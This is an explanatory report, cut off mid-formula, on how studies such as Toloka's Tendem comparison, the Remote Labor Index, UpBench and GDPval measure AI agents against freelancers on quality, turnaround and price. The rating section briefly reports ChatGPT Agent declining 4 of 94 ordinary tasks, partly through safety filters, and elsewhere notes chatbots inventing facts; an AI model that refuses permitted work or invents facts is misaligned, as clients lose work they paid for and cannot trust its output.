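# Measuring AI agents against freelance workers: quality, turnaround time, cost and the limits of task benchmarks

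## What is compared, and by which studies

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with software tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet editor, and produces finished work without human help. In 2025, several companies and research groups tested agents on the sort of jobs that clients buy from freelancers, such as a list of sales contacts, a market report, a translated web page or an animated advertisement. They compared each agent's result with what a person produced from the same instructions. Some also tested a system in which AI and people share the job.

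The comparisons matter to people who commission such work and to those who do it for a living. They are also evidence in the debate over how much remote work AI can automate. All of them use the terms "brief", the client's written description of the job with any input files, and "deliverable", the finished files or text that the client receives.

### How a freelance job runs

Several of the studies draw on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers for work at a computer. A job there usually begins with a client's post describing the work. Upwork advises clients to state the goal, deliverables, deadline, skills and budget, and to explain what success looks like. In one real post that Upwork has published, a client wants sales contacts at companies that make mobile apps. The client attaches a spreadsheet of apps and asks the freelancer to delete those whose makers are headquartered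 outside the United States. For each remaining app, the freelancer is to find two to four people, preferably in marketing or growth, and list their names, email addresses, job titles and LinkedIn profiles.

Freelancers who want the job reply with proposals. The client reads them, looks at the applicants' earlier work and reviews, may hold an interview by message or video, and picks someone. According to Upwork, most clients hire within three days of posting the job. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time and Upwork bills the client every Monday. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a sum for the whole job or for each stage (a milestone), and the client pays it into escrow in advance. Upwork holds the money until the client approves the work.

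Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones* describes how clients approve work. Once the freelancer submits the work, the client has 14 days to accept it or request changes, and a revised version starts a new 14-day period. If the client does nothing, Upwork treats the work as approved and releases the money. The client can also add a bonus, pay less than the agreed sum, or cancel the contract, after which the freelancer has seven days to respond and dispute the non-payment. On top of the freelancer's pay, the client owes Upwork a fee of 3 or 5 percent on the basic plan and 8 or 10 percent on the business plan.

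Finished fixed-price freelance jobs are useful to researchers because each has a price, a defined output and a person who did it. Ordinary employment rarely offers these for a single task. A salary covers hundreds of tasks, many of which never produce a separate file, and hardly anyone records what each one cost. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind a test called the Remote Labor Index, gives much the same reason for choosing freelance work. With a clear brief, price and deliverable, a test can show whether AI can replace the freelancer for an entire project, which is harder than helping with parts of it. The client's approval is also useful because evaluators can ask the same question the client faced, which is whether a reasonable buyer would accept the work.

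Freelance jobs also suit the format of a test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, point out that the Remote Labor Index gives the agent only the information it needs. They think this is fairly realistic for freelancing, where a project comes with little context, but much tidier than office work, where an employee has to find the relevant files among many others. However, in all three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) they reviewed, an agent gets one brief and returns one set of outputs, whereas a freelancer can ask the client questions along the way and the client can send the work back.

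### The workers and the outcomes

When an agent works alone, the model reads the brief, makes a plan and takes an action, such as opening a web page or running a short program. It then reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating these steps until it has a deliverable to hand in. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, files and a way to act. Some tests use a finished product that combines model and scaffold, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. In others, researchers put a model into a scaffold they chose or built, so the score reflects the scaffold as well as the model.

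A freelancer working alone does the job from the brief and hands in the deliverable. "Alone" means only that the study provides no AI. Freelancers normally choose their own tools, which may include a chatbot, so the human baseline (the human work that researchers compare with the AI's) can contain some AI work.

A hybrid system is a service or workflow in which AI and human experts work on the same job. The expert's share of the work varies greatly. In a light version, the agent produces everything, and the expert only reads the draft, lists its faults and lets the agent try again. In a heavier version, the expert approves the agent's plan, takes over the steps that go wrong and checks the final files. Because these are different products with different costs, a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

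The outcomes compared are quality, turnaround time and price. Quality is how well the deliverable does what the brief asks, and most of the studies express it as the share of jobs whose deliverable met a stated standard. Turnaround time runs from posting a job to receiving the result. It consists of connection time, before anyone starts work, and execution time, from the start of work to delivery. A freelancer's turnaround time includes nights and time spent on other clients' jobs, so it can far exceed the hours worked. Price can mean what the client pays or what the work costs the supplier, and the two can differ by the supplier's margin.

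### The five main studies

All five studies rely wholly or partly on test tasks that the organisation running the evaluation gathered or wrote itself. That organisation therefore decides what counts as a typical job.

Toloka ran the most direct comparison in November 2025. In *Tendem*, Chernyshev, Artemova and colleagues (2025) gave 94 tasks in sales, operations, marketing and analysis to ChatGPT Agent, to freelancers hired on Upwork separately for each task, and to Tendem, Toloka's own service, which combines AI with human experts. They measured quality, time and price, assuming that customers judge a job on each of these independently. They neither told the freelancers to use AI nor forbade it.

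The Remote Labor Index is a joint project of Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, most of them past work bought from freelancers. They gave the briefs to six AI agents and had evaluators compare each result with the professional's deliverable. The study included no hybrid system. The index is still running. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models, and Scale's research arm ran the human ratings.

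*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), built by Upwork's own staff, uses 322 jobs that freelancers had completed on the site and clients had paid for. It includes only simple fixed-price jobs with a single milestone, and excludes hourly work because its scope and outcome are harder to define. Three agents, running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, first tried the jobs alone. Expert freelancers marked the results, and agents that failed could try again using the experts' comments. The study compares the agents with the original freelancers only indirectly. The freelancers' payment shows that a person could do each job, but the experts did not see what those freelancers had delivered. Upwork presents the same work to the public as its Human+Agent Productivity Index.

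*GDPval*, from OpenAI, covers work well beyond freelancing. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. In one task, as Brand and Burnham summarise it, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote for a prospective client. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the work of seven AI models with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. GDPval covers hybrid human-AI work only by estimating how much time and money an expert might save by trying a model first.

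*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, uses far fewer tasks and looks more closely at how the work gets done. The researchers chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three Upwork workers for each task, 48 in total, and recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, a commercial agent called Manus, and the open-source OpenHands scaffold with two different models. The team also paired a person with an agent on data-analysis tasks that the agent had failed alone.

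Three of the five studies come from companies that sell one of the things compared. Toloka sells Tendem, which it opened to early users on 18 November 2025, the month of the study (Toloka, *Tendem introduces a new standard for getting work done better and faster*, 2025). It uses the study's results to promote the service on a product page, *Introducing Tendem*. Megorskaya, Toloka's founder, names Jeff Bezos and the technology company Nebius among its backers. Upwork earns fees when clients hire freelancers. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, it now also sells finished work from systems that combine people and machines, so it benefits from evidence that agents do better with human help. OpenAI sells four of the seven models in GDPval.

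Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale AI sells any of the six agents in the original Remote Labor Index, although Scale AI developed the scaffold that some of the models ran on. Wang and colleagues had grants from the Sloan Foundation, the US Office of Naval Research and Open Philanthropy, and their lead author held a Google PhD fellowship.

Toloka sells the hybrid service it tested. This does not make its measurements wrong, but it matters because whoever runs such a study has to make many choices that no rule settles, such as which jobs to include and which freelancers to hire. As precautions, Toloka hid the names of the systems from its raters and published the tasks with every system's output, so others can regrade the work. But regrading cannot correct a slanted choice of tasks or freelancers. Toloka's study is also the fullest comparison, as the only one of the five that ran an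 agent, freelancers and a hybrid service side by side on its whole set of tasks.

### One contact list, three rankings

The job for the client with the spreadsheet of mobile apps shows why quality, time and price need to be considered separately. Toloka's collection includes tasks that involve collecting business contacts, so the figures from Chernyshev and colleagues give a rough idea of what that client could expect. Those figures cover all 94 tasks, and the results for a contact list alone may differ.

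| | ChatGPT Agent | Upwork freelancer | Tendem (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that raters judged ready for the client | 40.4% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
| Median turnaround time | about 8 minutes | 35.0 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Median price per task | none (subscription) | $50 | $32 |
| Average price per task | none (subscription) | $48 | $69 |

The median turnaround time is under ten minutes for ChatGPT Agent, about 16.5 hours for Tendem, the hybrid service, and about 35 hours for the freelancer. Tendem's results are the best in quality, followed by the freelancer's and then the agent's. Six in ten of the agent's results are not ready to use as they stand.

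The agent is also the cheapest, at least for a client who already pays for the subscription. Tendem costs less than the freelancers on the median task but more on average, because a few difficult tasks took a lot of expert time. A client buying a single list might reasonably go by the median, but a company ordering hundreds of varied jobs should go by the average, which makes the freelancers cheaper. The comparison is also a little uneven, since Toloka counts Tendem's price as the cost of human labour plus AI usage, which may not be what a customer pays.

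The right ranking to use depends on what the client wants the list for. A salesperson who needs a few names to call before lunch can use the agent's spreadsheet and skip the bad entries. But if the list is going straight into a mass mailing, dead addresses and companies in the wrong country may do more harm than a day's delay.

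## Where the tasks and the human work come from

The freelancers' 53.2 percent in Toloka's comparison depends on which jobs Toloka set and whom it hired to do them. The other studies made these choices differently. Some used tasks people wrote for a test, and others began with work clients ordered.

### Tasks written for a test

According to the *Tendem* study, Toloka picked common categories of work from the freelance marketplaces Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer to approximate the mix of paid knowledge work there. It then commissioned practitioners to write new tasks in each category, with clear acceptance criteria and any files the job needed, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF. The tasks contain no personal data and avoid regulated fields such as medicine and law. Of the 94 tasks, 28 are in operations, 24 in marketing, 22 in analysis and 20 in sales. Collecting business contacts and writing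 market or competitor reports account for 18 tasks each, together more than a third of the total.

New tasks don't expose any client's secrets, and an agent is unlikely to find a finished answer to them online. Toloka could also post them on Upwork like any other job, so the freelancers bid for them and did them for real money.

The drawback of writing tasks for a study is that no client ever needed the results. The task writer takes the category names from the market but decides the length, difficulty and wording of each task. Having to supply clear acceptance criteria also leads the writer to produce a better brief than many clients do. A client who forgets to mention something usually finds out when the freelancer asks about it.

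OpenAI also used newly written tasks for GDPval, but it asked experienced professionals to base them on their own work. Each professional wrote a request, attached reference files and supplied a finished deliverable. They also matched the request to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, so that the tasks would cover a broad range of the occupation's activities.

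Each task then goes through review. AI models flag possible problems, such as a task that looks as if it would take only five minutes. A generalist checks the task against the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation judges whether it is typical and whether a colleague could do it with the materials provided. A third reviewer sends the task back with comments until it is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of five human reviews per task and a minimum of three.

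Experts rated OpenAI's full set of tasks 4.43 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation. OpenAI drew these reviewers mainly from the people who had written tasks, so the rating is partly their view of each other's work. Toloka offers no comparable evidence for its tasks.

GDPval's briefs are also unusually complete, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation. Its researchers tested how much this matters by cutting the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This suggests that GDPval overstates how well a model would handle a vaguer request. The result is weaker evidence about the gap between models and people, since a person would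 probably also do worse with less information.

Written tasks can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent of GDPval's tasks assume a current date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, took some of their 16 tasks from TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark set in a simulated software company. Such a company does little design or general writing, so they added tasks to cover those skills, such as making a company landing page and designing a logo. They chose tasks to represent skills that many occupations share, not to match what clients buy. Each task comes with a program that checks intermediate steps as well as the final result. This makes the tasks easy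 to repeat under the same conditions, but 16 tasks, some set in an invented company, are weak evidence about the freelance market as a whole.

### Jobs that clients had ordered

The Remote Labor Index bought finished work from freelancers. It posted a job on Upwork for each category that suited its test and hired freelancers to hand over samples of past projects, each with the brief, the input files and the deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues report that 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects and were paid between $15 and $200 for each, with an average of $41. The team also commissioned some custom work and got permission to use digital work it had found online. Most of the final projects are therefore jobs that a client paid for.

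Over several rounds of review, the team cut the collection to 240 projects, removing those that lacked necessary material, required contact with the client or used files that its web viewer could not display. It edited many of the others, blurring clients' faces, replacing company names and logos with invented ones, and asking freelancers for better copies of low-resolution images. It also organized every brief into three parts, covering the work, the materials provided and the deliverables, and kept the client's wording where it could. In a few projects the freelancer had delivered features that the edited brief does not mention, and the team told evaluators to ignore them.

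Brand and Burnham consider the index more realistic than GDPval because of this origin. Clients paid for most of these projects, and the work includes fiddly details that a task author might leave out. However, the researchers got the briefs from freelancers who had already finished the jobs, so the briefs may include things that the clients explained only later.

The freelancers also decided which projects to offer and had to confirm that they had the right to sell them. Brand and Burnham point out that poorly paid contributors have little incentive to preserve the nuance of a job. Freelancers paid an average of $41 might well choose a project that is easy to package over a typical one.

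The team keeps 230 of the 240 projects private. This prevents AI developers from training on them, but outsiders can inspect only the other ten.

Upwork's researchers built UpBench from paid, single-milestone jobs in the company's own records. Expert freelancers then read each job post and its attachments to check that the post contained everything needed to do the work without substantial follow-up questions and did not identify the client or anyone else. The experts' instructions list common faults, such as a broken link, a job that requires access to the client's online shop, or a post that should include a certain number of documents but has only examples attached. A second expert verified the jobs that qualified.

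Clients wrote these posts to hire someone, so the posts contain specific requirements. One client wants six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters. Another will not pay until the freelancer has replaced any invalid email addresses.

Yi and colleagues did not use the messages between client and freelancer, where the two sides may have clarified or changed the job. They also chose jobs for feasibility rather than to mirror the marketplace. Of the 322 jobs, 91 are in engineering and architecture and only 12 are in translation. All 322 are deliberately simple, so an agent's success rate on UpBench is probably higher than it would be on Upwork jobs in general.

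Taking tasks from real jobs thus makes less difference than one might expect, because all these collections leave out the conversation between client and worker. People who write new tasks put the missing information into the brief, and researchers who use old jobs discard those that need questions. The standard instructions for agents in the Remote Labor Index even forbid questions. Yet asking questions is part of the service Toloka sells, since Tendem's AI is supposed to ask the client about unclear points before it plans the job.

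### Who did the human work

Toloka posted each task on Upwork and looked at the applicants' experience, price and job success score, which Upwork bases on how past contracts turned out. It preferred the cheapest candidate with a score above 80 percent, or a promising newcomer. It took the lowest acceptable bid without negotiating.

Toloka presents this rule as a way to make the comparison fair. It is simple, it leaves less room to pick weak freelancers on purpose, and many clients with a small job do choose the cheapest bidder who looks competent. But it puts the freelancers at a disadvantage. Tendem's experts pass admission tests, receive training and remain under quality checks, and Toloka's policy for ChatGPT Agent was to use the highest subscription tier available. The 53.2 percent therefore reflects what a thrifty client gets from Upwork, and a client who pays more for a proven specialist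 may do better.

Upwork's researchers were much stricter in choosing people to write criteria and grade the agents' work for UpBench. Every expert had a 100 percent satisfaction score and one of the site's two top badges. However, these experts only judged the work and were not part of any human baseline.

Wang and colleagues looked for workers with relevant education and current professional experience, and screened them by portfolio and client ratings. With three people on each task, one bad hire affects the result less than it would in Toloka's study. The workers also knew that software was recording their screens, which may have made them more careful than usual.

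The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had, on average, worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, completed 89 earlier jobs and earned $23,364. Brand and Burnham describe the hours and earnings as minimums that every freelancer met, but Mazeika and colleagues report them as averages, so some freelancers may have had far less experience.

For this index, the selection of projects matters more than the freelancers' experience. The team kept a project only if a reasonable client would accept the freelancer's work, so the human baseline passes by construction and excludes projects that freelancers abandoned, botched or had to refund. Toloka's freelancers, by contrast, took on new jobs and could fail, and raters judged nearly half of their results not ready for the client. The index therefore measures whether an agent can match a project that went well, not whether a client would do better with the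 agent than with a freelancer whose work might not be acceptable.

GDPval has the most experienced people, so its human baseline is much more demanding than a low bidder on Upwork. OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, and the experts averaged 14. Candidates also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 percent of those who applied to write tasks. The experts' former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital.

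Even experienced professionals can produce poor deliverables, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of time and cost savings ignore this possibility. GDPval's experts do have an advantage over Toloka's freelancers, because they write both the request and the deliverable and so know exactly what the request means. A freelancer who reads a stranger's brief can misunderstand it, just as an agent can.

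### Freelancers who use AI

Toloka left the use of AI up to its freelancers, and recent surveys suggest that many of them probably used it. MBO Partners, a US company that helps businesses engage independent contractors, found that 74 percent of independent workers used generative AI in 2025, up from 65 percent in 2024 and barely a third in 2023. Fiverr's *Freelancing & Future of Work Statistics* reports 76 percent, from the marketplace's own 2025 survey. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed others for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, and found that 79 percent used AI in their work.

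These figures count people who use AI for some of their work, so the share of jobs that involve AI may be lower. Wang and colleagues measured AI use directly, from screen recordings of workers who could use any tools they liked. AI tools appeared in 24.5 percent of the workflows, or about 12 of the 48. The sample is small and dates from 2025, and the share may well have grown since.

A client usually cannot tell which jobs were done with AI. Among the freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 of 41 said they mention AI only if the client asks, and five said they were fully open about it from the start. Most of those who stayed silent did so because they saw AI as an ordinary tool, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared disclosing it to telling a boss which email software you use. Nearly two-thirds of workers believed that clients could recognise AI use most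 of the time. The clients were less sure, rating their own ability to detect it at 3.11 on a five-point scale. The platforms provided no detection tools.

The same study found that freelancers look for hints about whether AI is acceptable. Many treat a large volume of work, a short deadline and low pay as silent permission. One participant said they would take an order for 500 Excel tasks by the following Wednesday as a clear sign that AI was allowed. Toloka's jobs partly fit this description, since they include much routine data work and went to the lowest acceptable bidder with no mention of AI.

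Toloka's result still applies to a client deciding whether to post a job on Upwork, because that client's freelancer may also use AI. But the 53.2 percent does not measure what people can do without AI. It could overstate or understate that ability, since a freelancer might use a chatbot to catch omissions or might pass on its invented facts. AI use also makes the comparison with Tendem less clear, because some of the "human-only" jobs may have been informal hybrids of a person and a chatbot.

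Wang and colleagues found that workers who gave AI a single step of the job were 24.3 percent faster than those who worked without it. Workers who relied on AI for the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and correct its output. About three-quarters of the AI users were in the faster group, so the first figure rests on roughly nine recordings and the second on roughly three. The slower workers may also have been less skilled to begin with, so the recordings cannot show that AI caused the difference.

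Researchers who want a baseline without AI could forbid it, but freelancers might misread the ban or hide their AI use. Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written AI policies to another 100 freelancers. When a policy banned AI, the freelancers tended to think it allowed somewhat more than the client intended. Some of the confusion came from the clients, whose "no AI" rules sometimes permitted it for drafting or administration. Freelancers also often saw a ban as a reason not to disclose any use, since disclosure would confirm that they had broken the rule.

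Banning AI can also change who takes part in a study. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in data from February to June 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. When it began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, many more developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks the missing developers probably make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. A freelance study that banned AI could lose the same kind of people, and its baseline would then describe only those still willing to work without it.

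It is easier to ask freelancers, after they deliver, which tools they used. Only three of the 41 people Hwang and colleagues interviewed said they would not disclose AI use at all, so a direct question should reveal much of it. Screen recordings are more reliable, but they are intrusive and may change how people work.

The problem is probably smaller for the Remote Labor Index. Most of its projects with a known completion date were finished in the five years before the study. Those from 2021 or early 2022 predate ChatGPT, and most independent workers were still not using generative AI in 2023. The professionals' deliverables for more recent projects may contain some AI work. UpBench's scores are unaffected because it does not compare the agents' results with a freelancer's.

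### One agent against two baselines

Two of the studies compare the AI's deliverable with the human's in their main result. The Remote Labor Index reports an automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. GDPval reports a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work or call it equal to the expert's. Both figures depend on how good the human work is, as a calculation with Toloka's numbers shows.

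Suppose an agent's result is ready for the client on 40.4 percent of tasks and a freelancer's on 53.2 percent. Suppose also that a result is either ready or not, and that the agent's success on a task is independent of the freelancer's. Multiplying their success or failure rates then gives the probability of each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Freelancer's result ready (53.2%) | Freelancer's result not ready (46.8%) |
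|---|---|---|
| Agent's result ready (40.4%) | 21.5%: tie | 18.9%: agent better |
| Agent's result not ready (59.6%) | 31.7%: freelancer better | 27.9%: tie |

The agent does worse than the freelancer only when the freelancer's result is ready and the agent's is not, which happens on 0.532 × 0.596 = 31.7 percent of tasks. On the other 68.3 percent, the agent is "at least as good".

If the same results are compared with a reference that is always ready, like the human deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, the right-hand column disappears, and the agent matches the reference only when its own result is ready. Its score falls to 40.4 percent, although its work has not changed. In general, if the agent succeeds on a share *a* of tasks and the human on a share *h*, the agent is at least as good as the human on a share 1 − *h*(1 − *a*) of tasks. When *h* is 1, this share is *a*.

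The higher score is also less useful to a client. Of the 68.3 points, 27.9 come from tasks on which both results are unusable. The Remote Labor Index counts an AI deliverable only if a reasonable client would accept it, so it excludes these ties. In practice, graders can often tell which of two flawed deliverables is better, so some of these ties would become losses for the agent.

The table also simplifies by treating the agent's and the freelancer's results as independent. Tasks that are hard for the agent are often hard for the freelancer too, so the two fail together more often than independence implies, which raises the agent's score. If the agent still succeeds on 40.4 percent of tasks and the freelancer on 53.2 percent, the share on which the agent is at least as good could be anywhere from 46.8 percent, if the agent fails on every task where the freelancer succeeds, to 87.2 percent,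 if their failures overlap as much as possible. Freelancers who use AI may push the figure up, because someone who sends the client an answer from the same chatbot will tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks as the agent.

Hiring has a similar effect. If a more careful client found freelancers whose work was ready on 75 percent of tasks, the agent's score under the original assumptions would drop from 68 to 55 percent. Toloka's published figures avoid this problem because its raters judged each result separately, so the agent's 40.4 percent would have been the same whichever freelancers Toloka had hired.

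## How the quality of finished work is rated

The same deliverable can pass under one study's method and fail under another's. Suppose an agent returns the client's spreadsheet of mobile apps with the right columns, at least two contacts for every app and tidy formatting, but one in five email addresses is dead. Toloka's raters ask whether a result is ready to use, so they would want corrections. UpBench's raters use a checklist and would pass the spreadsheet unless the checklist required working addresses. Raters for the Remote Labor Index compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's, so they would also consider how many dead addresses the professional's version contained.

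### Toloka's labels

In the *Tendem* study, raters gave each result one of four labels. "Good" means the client could use it as is, with at most trivial faults. "Mediocre" means it needs some edits, and "Bad" means it needs substantial rework. "Decline" means the system refused or did not attempt the task, either because of a safety filter or because the task was outside its field.

Raters also label accuracy, completeness and style separately. For accuracy, the facts and figures must be correct and current, and citing a source does not excuse a wrong statement. Completeness means the result contains everything the brief asks for, so the client can use it without a follow-up. Style covers structure, grammar, tone, consistent units and the right file format. Raters assign the overall label by judging whether the result does what the client wanted, not by averaging the other three labels. The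 Good rate counts only the overall label.

Toloka recruited the raters from its professional network and made them pass an entrance exam. One rater judged each task and wrote brief notes to justify the labels. Toloka spot-checked a large share of the labels, but the study does not report how often a second person agreed. Agreement matters because the difference between Good and Mediocre is small. One rater might call a missing unit in one column a trivial fault and rate the work Good, while another might call it a necessary edit and rate the work Mediocre.

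### Comparison with a professional's deliverable

A rater for the Remote Labor Index reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable and then examines the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues use a three-point scale:

1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
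3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate counts the 2s and 3s. Three people rate each deliverable independently, with a written justification, and the majority decides.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep raters' personal taste out of the verdict. A rater who dislikes a logo's colours should still pass it if an ordinary client would pay for it. Raters are also trained to allow the agent the same margin of error as the professional, so if the professional left out a minor component, the agent can too.

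Raters are allowed about 20 minutes per deliverable and take 11.4 minutes on average. They often finish early because they stop and fail the work as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable, and the early agents' flaws were often glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expect ratings to take longer as agents improve.

GDPval's graders only say which deliverable they prefer or call a tie, which doesn't show whether the losing deliverable is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. These experts most often rated the work acceptable but weaker. About 29 percent of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that called it catastrophic. In another 23 percent, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. A client who only needs something usable could therefore accept many of the deliverables that GDPval counts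 as losses.

### Checklists

For UpBench, an expert freelancer turns each job post into a rubric, a list of 5 to 20 separate criteria. Each criterion has one of four labels:

- **Critical:** the work is unacceptable without it.
- **Important:** the work should meet it.
- **Optional:** desirable but not essential.
- **Pitfall:** a fault to avoid, such as a factual error.

According to the instructions published by Yi and colleagues, a rater should be able to check each criterion within a minute or two, and its wording must not depend on opinion. For example, a criterion can require 90 to 120 words, but "work is of professional quality" is too subjective. Experts also leave out deadlines and anything about who does the work.

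Another expert freelancer then marks each criterion as pass or fail, skipping any that do not apply or that they lack the tools to check. The job counts as complete only if every critical and important criterion passes. The study also reports a rubric score, the share of all criteria that the work meets. A missing footnote lowers this score as much as a missing report if each has one criterion.

A job counts as complete only if the work meets every required criterion, so the completion rate depends on how finely the expert divides up the requirements. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of meeting each required criterion, independently of the others, it completes 59 percent of jobs with five such criteria (0.9⁵), 35 percent with ten and 12 percent with twenty. The effect is smaller in practice because failures tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the brief, for example, will miss several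 criteria at once. Even so, two experts could write different rubrics for the same job and get different completion rates from the same work.

The agents may also have had help. UpBench's published algorithm gives the agent the rubric along with the job, even on the first attempt. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the agents knew exactly what the raters would check, which is information a freelancer doesn't get from a job post.

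In preliminary tests, Mazeika and colleagues found that a deliverable could satisfy every item in a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where much of what makes work good is hard to write down. They rejected rubrics in favour of an overall judgement, modelled on how reviewers assess papers and grant applications.

One of the index's projects shows how a rubric can miss a fault. A client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise (a pointed oval), and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety judged the version by Anthropic's Fable 5 much better than earlier models' attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. That version would have met a rubric that required a marquise stone, prongs and two colours of gold. An expert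 could add a criterion for the shape of the prongs, but would have to anticipate that fault.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics do not capture taste, polish or communication, all of which affect whether a client accepts the work. But a rubric gives the worker specific problems to fix, which UpBench's agents need for their second attempts. An overall verdict is closer to the client's decision but harder for someone else to check.

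### What blinding can hide

Toloka hid the systems' names and showed all results in the same interface. OpenAI removed model names from the file names in GDPval. These steps stop raters from favouring a system because of its name.

But raters may still be able to tell from the work where it came from. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. They left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work under test. Toloka warns that the style of a result may affect its rating. A rater who recognises a chatbot's style might look harder for invented facts, or might be impressed by the neat layout. Toloka's raters come from its own network, so some might also recognise the format of a Tendem report.

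Raters for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the professional's, because they use it as the standard. Their training also covers common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text inside images or a house that changes between views. This helps them catch real defects, but it may make them stricter with the agent than they would be with an unknown freelancer. Raters also make allowances for errors that the professional made too, which has the opposite effect, and Mazeika and colleagues do not measure which effect is larger.

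### Toloka's results

Toloka publishes percentages, which convert to whole numbers out of 94 tasks.

| | Tendem (hybrid) | Upwork freelancer | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good overall | 70 (74.5%) | 50 (53.2%) | 38 (40.4%) |
| Mediocre overall | 15 (16.0%) | 24 (25.5%) | 18 (19.1%) |
| Bad overall | 8 (8.5%) | 20 (21.3%) | 34 (36.2%) |
| Decline | 1 (1.1%) | 0 | 4 (4.3%) |
| Good for accuracy | 74.5% | 63.8% | 48.9% |
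| Good for completeness | 81.9% | 59.6% | 48.9% |
| Good for style | 70.2% | 59.6% | 51.1% |

Tendem's lead over the freelancers is largest in completeness, at 22 points, compared with about 11 points in both accuracy and style. Toloka suggests that this is because Tendem checks the work against the client's requirements during the task. The raters judge the result by much the same requirements. The study doesn't mention letting freelancers revise their work, so some of their 24 Mediocre results might have become Good after one message from the client.

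Tendem's ratings are slightly inconsistent. Raters called 70 of its results Good overall but only 66 Good for style, so at least four were rated ready for the client even though, by the study's definitions, their style needed edits. If those four counted as Mediocre, Tendem's lead over the freelancers would shrink from 21 to 17 points. It is impossible to tell from the published totals whether the freelancers' results include similar cases.

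A client willing to do some editing can also use the Mediocre results. Counting them brings the share of usable results to 90 percent for Tendem, 79 percent for the freelancers and 60 percent for ChatGPT Agent. This widens the freelancers' lead over ChatGPT Agent from 13 to 19 percentage points.

### How certain the differences are

Toloka compared Tendem with the freelancers using a z-test, which divides the difference between two percentages by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary from sample to sample. Tendem's 70 Good results, against the freelancers' 50, put it 21.3 percentage points ahead. If both groups had the same Good rate, the standard error would be about 7.0 points, so z is 21.3 / 7.0 = 3.04. The published p-value of 0.0012 is the probability of a lead at least this large if Tendem were no better.

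This is a one-sided test, which checks only whether Tendem is better. A two-sided test also checks whether the freelancers are better, and is the safer choice when the company running the test sells one of the products. It doubles the p-value to 0.0024, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for Tendem's lead is 8 to 35 points. The data therefore support a real advantage on tasks like these, but its size is very uncertain.

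The evidence that freelancers do better than ChatGPT Agent is weaker. Freelancers have 50 Good results and ChatGPT Agent has 38, a difference of 12.8 points. The two-sided p-value is 0.08, above the 0.05 threshold, and the interval runs from about −1 to 27 points. The freelancers' lead is clearer when Mediocre results count as usable, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.005. That comparison needs some caution because Toloka did not choose it as its main measure and a reader can pick it after seeing the results.

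The z-test also assumes that the two percentages come from separate sets of tasks, but Tendem, the freelancers and the agent all did the same 94 tasks. Their results tend to be correlated because hard tasks are often hard for everyone. If the same person rates all the results on a task, that rater's strictness also adds to the correlation.

A paired test, such as McNemar's, deals with this by comparing the results task by task. It ignores the tasks on which both workers succeed or both fail, since these do not show who is better. It then asks whether the remaining tasks favour one side by more than chance would. If Tendem alone succeeds on *b* tasks and the freelancer alone on *c*, then

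z ≈ (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

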